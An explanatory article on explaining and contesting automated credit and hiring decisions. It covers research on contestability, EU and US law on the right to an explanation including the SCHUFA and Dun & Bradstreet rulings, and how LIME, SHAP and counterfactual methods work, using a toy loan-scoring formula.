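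Their other example is an imaginary Facebook tool that lets users change details about themselves and see how their News Feed changes. A user might learn that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats, but he would not learn why Facebook built its ranking around engagement. He might also stop asking because he felt he had an answer.

Gillis and Simons therefore want operators to justify the design of their systems to a regulator with real powers. The regulator would ask what the system is for, why the operator chose to predict one outcome rather than another, how it selected the training data and inputs, and how human discretion affects the results. This differs from justifying a single refusal by citing the applicant's low income. The toy lender would have to defend its decision to count years at an address, perhaps by showing that it had considered people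 who move often for work.

People often fail to understand or act on what companies disclose to them. But a regulator could approve every design choice and still never notice that one applicant's file contains a stranger's missed payment, an error the applicant has the strongest reason to look for.

### Explanations that shift the blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima et al., 2022) argues that explanations can make accountability worse. If a system appears to give its own reasons, people may blame the system and overlook its developers. They may also blame the people the decision is about, wrongly believing that those people have control over an algorithm that comes with explanations.

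The toy lender could truthfully tell the applicant that four years at the current address would have been enough, but this makes the refusal sound like the result of moving house. The applicant may have moved to look after a parent, and in any case the lender chose to count the years. Lima and colleagues warn that designers could deliberately scapegoat algorithms and the people subject to them, and they call for hard regulation to prevent it. Their argument is about how people might assign blame, so it does not establish how often such scapegoating happens. A lender could reduce the risk by writing "we chose to count years at your address" and giving its reason.

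### Recourse and contestability

Advice to stay at the same address for two more years gives the toy applicant recourse. If the applicant instead wants to contest the refusal because the missed payment was someone else's, they need a different counterfactual, showing that correcting the file would change the decision.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. Recourse assumes that a loan applicant accepts the decision and cooperates with the lender, who gives advice. Contesting a decision is adversarial, and the lender may lose trust or face a lawsuit if the applicant finds an error.

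Advice about recourse has to concern things people can change, such as their savings or work experience, while a complaint about discrimination often concerns things they cannot easily change, such as race or age. Software that looks for the easiest change an applicant could make will therefore tend to leave out the facts the applicant would need for a complaint.

### What counts as a wrong decision

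To contest a decision, people need to know what would make it wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims. A decision is *normatively correct* if it fits the fact that the decision-maker cares about. A bank cares about whether an applicant will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is normatively incorrect.

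The bank cannot know this fact in advance. It has to rely on features such as income and decide how much risk to accept. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true probability that people with those features repay, given the bank's threshold. In symbols:

- **Normatively correct decision:** approve if *y* = 1, where *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise.
- **Epistemically correct decision:** approve if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with features *x*, and *τ* is the threshold.
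- **Actual decision:** approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is what the file contains.

The actual decision can therefore be wrong because of an error in the model or in the file. Suppose the toy lender wants to approve people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and believes that a score of 8 corresponds to a 90% chance. If 94% of people with the applicant's income, payment record and time at their address repay, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. If only 85% repay, the refusal is epistemically correct but may still be normatively incorrect, because the applicant may be one of the 85% who would repay.

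Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest:

1. **Normative contestability:** the lender misjudged this person, who would have repaid.
2. **Epistemic contestability:** the lender misjudged what this person's features warrant.
3. **Somewhere contestability:** the lender would make an epistemically incorrect decision about someone with similar features.
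4. **Somewhere inaccuracy:** the model's probability is wrong for someone with similar features, even if the decision about them is right.

If the file is correct, epistemic contestability implies both "somewhere" levels, because the neighbourhood of similar people includes the applicant. The reverse does not hold, because most models make mistakes somewhere, so a mistake about a similar person is only weak evidence of a mistake about the applicant.

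All four levels take the lender's aims and risk tolerance as given. Someone who thinks a 90% threshold is too strict, or that the data reflect past discrimination, has to object on ethical grounds. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such objections aside.

### Why explanations find errors only nearby

Many researchers hope that explanations will expose wrong decisions by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues produced such a clash using 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, and it is hard to see why asking for more money should help. They had let the model overfit, meaning that it learned quirks of the data, and it was right only 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time, because 70% of the people in the data were good credit risks.

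If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision and receive different ones, at least one decision is wrong. It may be the approval, so the difference does not prove that the refusal was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME approximates a model near one case with a weighted sum, which indicates whether each input raises or lowers the estimate. Anchors are conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same for similar cases.

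They use a small artificial example to show that each method can reveal a real error while the decision it explains is correct. A single number *x* between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and is also their true probability of repayment. The lender approves people whose estimated probability is above 0.5. But its model wrongly estimates 2*x* for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for everyone else, so the lender approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of everyone above 0.5. The table gives one case for each method, with the first slightly adapted.

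| Applicant | Explanation | Correct intuition that it contradicts | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.2, rightly refused | Counterfactual: the lender would approve at 0.26 | Very similar people should get the same decision | The approval at 0.26 is wrong |
| *x* = 0.6, rightly approved | LIME: a higher *x* lowers the estimate | A higher *x* should raise it | The estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.6, but all decisions between 0.5 and 0.7 are right |
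| *x* = 0.55, rightly approved | Anchor: the lender approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 | Anyone below 0.5 should be refused | The approval at 0.49 is wrong |

LIME supports only the weakest of the four levels, because a model can get its probabilities wrong and still make the right decisions. LIME supports even that level only if its approximation is close enough to the model.

The argument also relies on people's intuitions being correct, and often they are not. Applicants aged 17 and 18 may be alike in every other way, but the lender has good reason to treat them differently if only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan.

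Such explanations may still be useful for contesting decisions. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and they consider the first kind enough to make a decision contestable. A loan officer who learned that the applicant would have got the loan by asking for 38 more should at least look at the application again.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

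Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can, by the lender's own standards, justify reversing a decision: predictive multiplicity, incorrect feature values and overruling evidence.

*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about a person. It can arise from arbitrary choices that developers make in training, such as the random numbers they start from. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. A model picked at random has a 70% chance of being wrong if approval is correct and a 30% chance if refusal is correct, so the chance of error is at least 30% either way. In general, it is at least the smaller of the two shares, provided that the applicant's data are correct.

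If another formula subtracted one point per missed payment and predicted repayment as well as the toy formula does, the applicant would score 7 − 1 + 2 = 8 and get the loan. The refusal would then look arbitrary. But the second formula's result would not show that approval was correct, so multiplicity seems a better argument for careful review than for automatic reversal. Agreement between models would not prove a decision correct either, because they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

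*Incorrect feature values* are errors in the applicant's file. If the applicant proves that the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the score rises to 9. The lender can hardly reject this argument without casting doubt on its own formula. The applicant needs to see the file to find the error, and some way to learn that correcting it would change the result.

*Overruling evidence* is relevant information that the model did not use. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce drafts and handwritten notes, and the toy applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The formula does not include future salary, so a person has to judge how much the contract improves the chance of repayment, and the two sides may end up negotiating.

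Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem. If the lender's probabilities are correct, using more evidence should not increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. Their proof works for a lender that approves everyone more likely than not to repay, but fails for stricter lenders.

Suppose 91% of a group would repay, and a lender with a 90% threshold approves them all. It is wrong about 9% of them. New evidence then divides the group into two equal halves, with repayment rates of 93% and 89%. The lender now refuses the second half and is wrong about 48% of the whole group. It suffers fewer defaults, which may be what it cares about most. Extra evidence can therefore serve a cautious lender's aims while leading it to refuse more people who would have repaid. This is a reason to let applicants decide whether to submit such evidence, rather than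 have lenders collect it from everyone.

### Which errors counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals help people detect different errors. Counterfactuals are most useful for detecting discrimination. A rejected candidate who learns "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" has a strong basis for a complaint, even if race was not the main reason or some smaller change would also have secured the interview.

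Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. An employer's model might favour white men so that changing a candidate's race or gender alone makes no difference, but changing both does. The employer would have to test combinations of changes to find this, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of them.

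Some counterfactuals help only people who have other evidence. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, would have needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his score and did not affect his work. He had job reports that could support the last point, but another applicant might have none.

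A model can also apply a generally sound pattern to someone it does not fit. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause an excess of iron. If he knows enough medicine, he can use the counterfactual to argue that the reasoning does not apply to him. The prediction might still be right, since thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and fatigue, so a bad reason is grounds for a review but does not guarantee a different result.

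Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her file overstates her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the error if the bank happened to tell her what ratio it would have approved, and she noticed that her real ratio was already below it. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

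### Letting people ask their own questions

An operator that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can choose the harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting decision subjects ask the model their own what-if questions. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this, mainly so that people can test whether correcting an error would change the decision.

Operators would have to limit the number of questions, because the answers can reveal trade secrets or other people's data. An applicant who knew their own score and that the toy formula was a weighted sum could work out the rest of the formula with three more questions, each changing a single input. Complex models are harder to reconstruct. However, limiting the number of questions makes it easier to miss the one that matters.

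People may not know what to ask, either. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows everything about their own life but not which part of it explains a headache. Behm knew his diagnosis, but he might not have realised it was relevant to the personality test. Like Vredenburgh, Huang and Grote suggest caseworkers who know the model and earlier disputes. This would be expensive, and they don't say how much cost is tolerable.

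A study from March 2026 proposes a procedural right to ask what-if questions about a decision. Anyone who received an adverse decision could request access within 30 days and put up to 50 questions to the version of the model that decided their case. They would see the resulting scores but not the model's inner workings. For example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the employer requires 0.60. If she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71, she would have grounds for an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference.

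Operators could cheat by making the model behave better during these tests, as carmakers have done in emissions tests. The study therefore recommends unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test questions differently from real applications.

### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

The same study examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions, most of them American, to see whether explanations or evidence mattered more. Challengers had access to evidence if they could verify the inputs, compare themselves with others or test how the system behaved. Among resolved cases, challenges without this access succeeded 9% of the time. With access and no liability shield, nearly 97% succeeded. The main shield was Section 230, an American law that protects online platforms from many claims over content their users post.

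The quality of the operator's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, 94% of those who received a detailed explanation succeeded, and so did 94% of those who received none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

These figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a case if the evidence does not help them. Judges may also be more willing to grant access when a claim already looks strong. The study acknowledges these selection effects and describes its findings as diagnostic rather than causal.

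The 9% figure also calls for caution because it represents a single success, and the study's tables disagree on whether it was one of 11 cases or one of 13. That success came from public outcry over mass lockouts from a Californian benefits system, so access to evidence might not have mattered. The study counts *Twitter v. Taamneh* among the cases that failed because of Section 230, although the US Supreme Court decided it on the law of aiding and abetting. A better test would let a random selection of refused applicants use what-if questions, then compare how many decisions they overturned with how many the other applicants did.

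## What the law requires to be explained, and who checks it

European and American law both require lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. The rules differ in which decisions they cover and how much an applicant can learn. None of the rules requires anyone to check that an explanation is true before the applicant receives it, so a false one is usually discovered only if somebody complains, sues or investigates.

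| Rule | Which decisions it covers | What the applicant can get | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Whoever made the automated decision, including some credit bureaus |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the credit check, and a human review | The lender |
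| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The operator |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, whether a person or a machine decided | The specific principal reasons | The lender |

### The SCHUFA judgment of 2023

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its right to information about automated decisions depends on Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Organisations may make such decisions only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly agreed.

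If the toy lender's software refuses applicants without human involvement, the lender clearly owes them an explanation. Credit bureaus were a harder case, because a bureau such as SCHUFA calculates the score but a bank decides whether to lend. In case C-634/21, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that it made no decisions.

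The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is already an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the duty to explain would have fallen on the bank, which could not explain the score, instead of on SCHUFA, the credit agency that could. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the ruling left open how much information people should get.

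### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), a case about a phone contract that cost ten euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of its assessment. D&B went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

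D&B had told CK her score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The Austrian court found this insufficient. D&B provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what it disclosed.

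The information D&B had given CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, although D&B's actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford ten euros a month. The Vienna court worried that the right of access would be useless if organisations could provide incorrect information. It asked the CJEU, among other things, whether people must receive enough information to check whether an explanation is accurate.

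On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the organisation used. Its main purpose is to help them contest the automated decision. An organisation must provide the explanation even if its system is complex.

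Disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because the court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. It did not forbid organisations from adding such material to an explanation. The toy lender's formula is short enough to help many applicants, but the lender should also tell them which data it used and how that data affected their score.

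The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent, one that tells CK how far different data would have changed the result. The toy lender might therefore meet its duty with a counterfactual about the missed payment. But the CJEU did not say who should choose which data to vary, so the lender could offer only a counterfactual about the years at the address.

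On accuracy, the court gave CK only part of what the Vienna court had asked about. It confirmed that a different part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data. It also held that D&B would have to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the result it had told CK. It did not say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself. The court's adviser, in *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), had recommended giving people enough information to verify its accuracy.

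### The procedure for trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. It set out the following procedure instead:

1. The organisation claims that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data.
2. It gives the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court.
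3. The authority or court weighs the applicant's right to an explanation against the interests in secrecy.
4. It decides how much the applicant may see.

An authority or court can therefore get something close to model access, even if the applicant sees very little. But the CJEU asked it to weigh interests, not to confirm that the explanation is true, although the Vienna court had asked about both. Anyone with the formula, the applicant's file and the refusal letter could check the letter in a minute with the toy model, but for a complex model the authority would need a technical audit, which the procedure does not require it to carry out.

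### The German ruling of October 2026

Even after the CJEU's rulings, a refused applicant in Germany had to show that the bank had relied on SCHUFA's score, which was difficult because applicants cannot see how a bank decides.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four such cases. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with their stored data, the scores it had passed on over the previous year, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. If a score really decided whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed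 the ratings against each other, and it cannot refuse just by calling its method a trade secret.

The judges also made it easier for consumers to prove that the score mattered, and named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from them. If SCHUFA sends a bank a score and the bank promptly refuses the customer, courts should presume that the score caused the refusal. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the ruling, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule.

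Hubrig criticises the rest of the ruling, which gives people no right to the deeper explanation of how SCHUFA weighs their data until they have suffered a concrete disadvantage, such as losing a loan or a flat. Hubrig argues that this turns a right to control one's information into a way of limiting damage afterwards. The objection is fair, since it would be better to understand a score before applying for a mortgage. But people can still see and correct their data before being refused anything. Someone with a stranger's missed payment on file can get it removed, although they may not learn how much it affected their score.

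Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2026) took a similar view in June 2026. It confirmed that the right applies only where there is an automated decision with significant effects, and that a score can count as one if it plays a decisive part in someone else's decision. The German judges also questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA then calculated only for consumers themselves. A person might therefore get an explanation of the score a bank saw but not of the one SCHUFA had sent them.

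Both the old scores and the old law are being phased out. A new German provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, had complained that a revised draft still raised legal and practical questions and would not provide the intended legal certainty.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since the same day. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit check, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and ask the lender to review the credit check and the decision.

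This right covers many cases that the GDPR may miss, because the credit check only has to involve automated processing. If a loan officer at the toy lender looks at the score of 6, considers the applicant's other circumstances and then refuses, the decision may not be solely automated, but the lender would still owe an explanation under the directive. The applicant also doesn't have to find out whether the lender or the credit bureau was responsible for the decision, because the duty to explain falls on the lender.

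The directive is also narrower because it does not cover mortgages, jobs or welfare benefits. The lender carries out the review itself, so the person who checks the explanation may work for the company that wrote it. That reviewer might notice that a missed payment in the file belongs to a stranger, or might just repeat the calculation and get 6 again. National authorities supervise lenders but do not have to confirm individual explanations.

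### When the AI Act applies

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it does not have to be solely automated. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

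It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed much of the Act because, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028.

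The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026. On the plain wording, the right in Article 86 already applies.

An operator could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying them, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not yet apply. The right would then have no practical effect until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the EU could have postponed the right explicitly but didn't. The applicant's reading fits the text slightly better, but neither is certain until a court decides.

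Even if the right already applies, the operator may have trouble providing an explanation. The postponed duties include developers' obligations to document their systems and tell operators how to interpret the outputs. A bank that bought its scoring system might therefore have to explain a decision before the developer has to supply the information needed to do so.

The AI Act would probably not cover the toy lender. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, and the lender chose its three weights by hand. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive make no such distinction.

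### How explanation methods score against the AI Act

Operators of complex systems usually need software to produce explanations, but the AI Act does not say which methods are good enough. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, April 2026) tried to fill this gap by scoring ten common methods. It interpreted Article 86 as requiring explanations of individual decisions to be faithful, robust and short, where "robust" means that similar cases get similar explanations and that the explanations are hard to manipulate.

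The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on several properties. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed all of them. They divided the ratings by five and averaged them within each category, giving resistance to manipulation half weight because they thought Article 86 only partly required it. The overall score is the average of the three category scores. The table shows the results for five methods, calculated from these ratings.

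| Method | What it produces | Faithful | Robust | Short | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A feature attribution | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Conditions that almost always fix the decision | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | If-then rules, selected with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A weighted sum that approximates the model near one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

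DiCE loses most of its points because it can give different counterfactuals each time it runs. Counterfactuals therefore score only moderately well, although the CJEU suggested that they might be enough under the GDPR.

Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance but can be read as a percentage of regulatory alignment. That reading is too generous, because a method given the lowest rating, 1 out of 5, on everything would still score 0.20. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 20%, but that check did not cover the ratings, which involve much more judgment.

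The study also rates methods rather than individual explanations. SHAP gets the maximum score for faithfulness only when it calculates its values exactly, but operators often use approximations because exact calculation takes too long. A bank could therefore choose the top-rated method and still send an applicant a false explanation.

### American adverse-action notices

American law is older and in some ways simpler. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The lender cannot lawfully give as its only reason that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score, as in "Your score was 6 and we require 8."

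Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The commentary also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

Even accurate reasons can differ, because the commentary allows more than one way to select them. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 9 points for income, −2 for missed payments and 2 for years at their address. The toy applicant has 7, −3 and 2, so the main reason is income. The lender may instead compare the applicant with everyone who applied. If they averaged 8, −1 and 5, the main reason is the short time at the current address. The missed payment comes second both times, so a lender that gave only one reason would not mention it, even though it might be a mistake.

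In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible, stated in a circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. A lender that cannot identify the reasons for its model's decisions therefore cannot lawfully use the model to refuse credit. In 2023, the bureau added that lenders may not tick the closest reason on its sample form if that is not the real reason. The circulars only interpret Regulation B, so the duty to give specific, accurate reasons would remain even if the bureau withdrew them.

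Regulators can examine lenders' records and applicants can sue, but nobody routinely checks each notice against the model. An American applicant gets reasons more easily than a European one because the American doesn't have to show that the decision was automated. However, Regulation B doesn't give applicants a right to human review.

### Is there a right to an accurate explanation?

*A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) argues that the GDPR provides "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment lets organisations write their own explanations, and they have an interest in avoiding blame. Because people cannot insist on technical details such as the formula, they can hardly check what they are told. Some methods also produce contradictory explanations of the same model, so an organisation may be able to choose a convenient one. Explanations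 could then become a "procedural sedative" that calms people without helping them contest anything.

Metikoš adds that the trade-secret procedure is prone to delay because authorities and courts already have too much work. He would prefer the law to require interpretable models in high-stakes cases and to give critical outsiders as much access as possible. He hopes courts might read Article 86 of the AI Act this way, but admits this would take a radically different interpretation.

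The best reply is that the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so the toy lender breaks the law if it blames a refusal on an income threshold that does not exist. Authorities can demand all the information they need to investigate, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People therefore do have a right to an accurate explanation, but not a right to check it themselves.

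Courts have also enforced the duty. The original SCHUFA case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which decided in December 2025 that SCHUFA's explanation was inadequate. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the court held that general information was not enough and that SCHUFA had to explain how it had calculated this particular score. The court ordered the data protection authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority decide how.

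The reply is weaker in practice than on paper. Wiesbaden's decision came more than five years after the case began, and CK's judgment from the CJEU came more than five years after she won in Austria. Few people would litigate for that long over a phone contract. Mike (2026) similarly concludes that explanation methods are necessary for contesting decisions but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

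These powers also help only if someone suspects that an explanation is false. CK had grounds for suspicion because D&B had told her that her credit was very good, even though the phone company had just refused her. If D&B had sent her a plausible but false reason, such as a low income, she might have believed it, and no authority would have had a complaint to investigate.

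## How explanations of a decision are computed, and why they disagree

A lender can mislead an applicant without stating anything false, because a refusal usually has several true explanations and the lender chooses which one to send. Part of that choice is how the software computes the explanation. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, compute different things, and each has settings that someone must choose. The toy loan model doesn't need these methods because anyone can read its formula, but the formula makes their output easy to check.

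### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single case. For the refused applicant, LIME works as follows:

1. Create thousands of variations on the applicant, such as someone with an income of 33,000 euros and two missed payments.
2. Run the model on each variation and record the output.
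3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant.
4. Find the short weighted sum of inputs that best reproduces the outputs, with the closest variations counting most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

*f* is the lender's model, *x* is the applicant and *z* stands for each variation. *D* measures distance, σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises long explanations.

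The toy score is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights: 2 per 10,000 euros of income, −3 per missed payment and 1 per year at the address. To rank these, the lender has to put them on a common scale. It could, for example, multiply each weight by the factor's standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants differ. If the standard deviations are 20,000 euros, 0.7 missed payments and three years, the weights become 4, −2.1 and 3, so income now ranks first and missed payments last.

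LIME's explanation also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME is given only "approve" or "refuse" instead of the score. If the neighbourhood covers only variations with the same missed payment, an income within 1,000 euros of the applicant's and a time at the current address within half a year of the applicant's, the model refuses all of them. LIME would then give every feature a weight of zero. In a wider neighbourhood, the model would approve some variations, and the weights would no longer all be zero.

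Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves irregularly even near the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The operator can measure how well the sum fits the model and report the result with the explanation.

### SHAP: sharing out the difference from a comparison

SHAP compares an applicant's score with that of a baseline, such as the average applicant, and divides the difference among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its members.

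An input's effect can depend on which other inputs have already changed. Suppose a lender deducts four points from anyone who has a missed payment and earns less than 40,000 euros. The refused applicant meets both conditions and is compared with someone who earns 40,000 euros and has no missed payments. Starting from the second person, if we lower the income first, the score stays the same, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by four points. If we add the missed payment first, the score drops only when we lower the income. SHAP averages over both orders and assigns −2 to each input.

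For any number of inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs other than *i*, *n* is the number of inputs, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output given only the values of the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in expected output when *i* is added to *S*.

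In the toy model, the order makes no difference because each input adds or subtracts points regardless of the others. An input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the average. The average applicant earns 40,000 euros and has 0.5 missed payments, while the average approved applicant earns 50,000 euros and has 0.2 missed payments. Both averages for time at the address are three years.

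| | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 7 | −3 | 2 | 6 |
| Average applicant | 8 | −1.5 | 3 | 9.5 |
| **Difference from average applicant** | **−1** | **−1.5** | **−1** | **−3.5** |
| Average approved applicant | 10 | −0.6 | 3 | 12.4 |
| **Difference from average approved applicant** | **−3** | **−2.4** | **−1** | **−6.4** |

The refused applicant lost the most points through the missed payment when compared with all applicants, but through their income when compared with approved applicants. Both calculations are correct. The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, gives American lenders a similar choice of comparison.

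Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive kind with three properties: the contributions add up to the difference being explained, an absent input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to make that input matter more. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to a less principled way of dividing the points, but the theorem does not determine which comparison the lender should use.

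It also leaves open what it means for an input to be unknown. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software usually fills it with values from other people. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. The software can instead use values only from people who resemble the applicant in the known inputs, but the explanation can then attribute part of the score to an input the model ignores. If people in one postcode tend to earn less, learning the postcode lowers the expected score, even if the formula never uses postcodes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

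With 20 inputs, there are more than a million sets to consider, so a common version called KernelSHAP examines only a sample and estimates the rest.

### Counterfactual search: finding a small change that is enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Their search looks for an imaginary applicant *x′* who is as close as possible to the real one, *x*, and would receive the desired score *y′*. It minimises

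λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from the real applicant. The software repeats the search with a larger λ each time until the score is close enough to the desired one. It also starts from several random points, because a search can get stuck on a poor answer.

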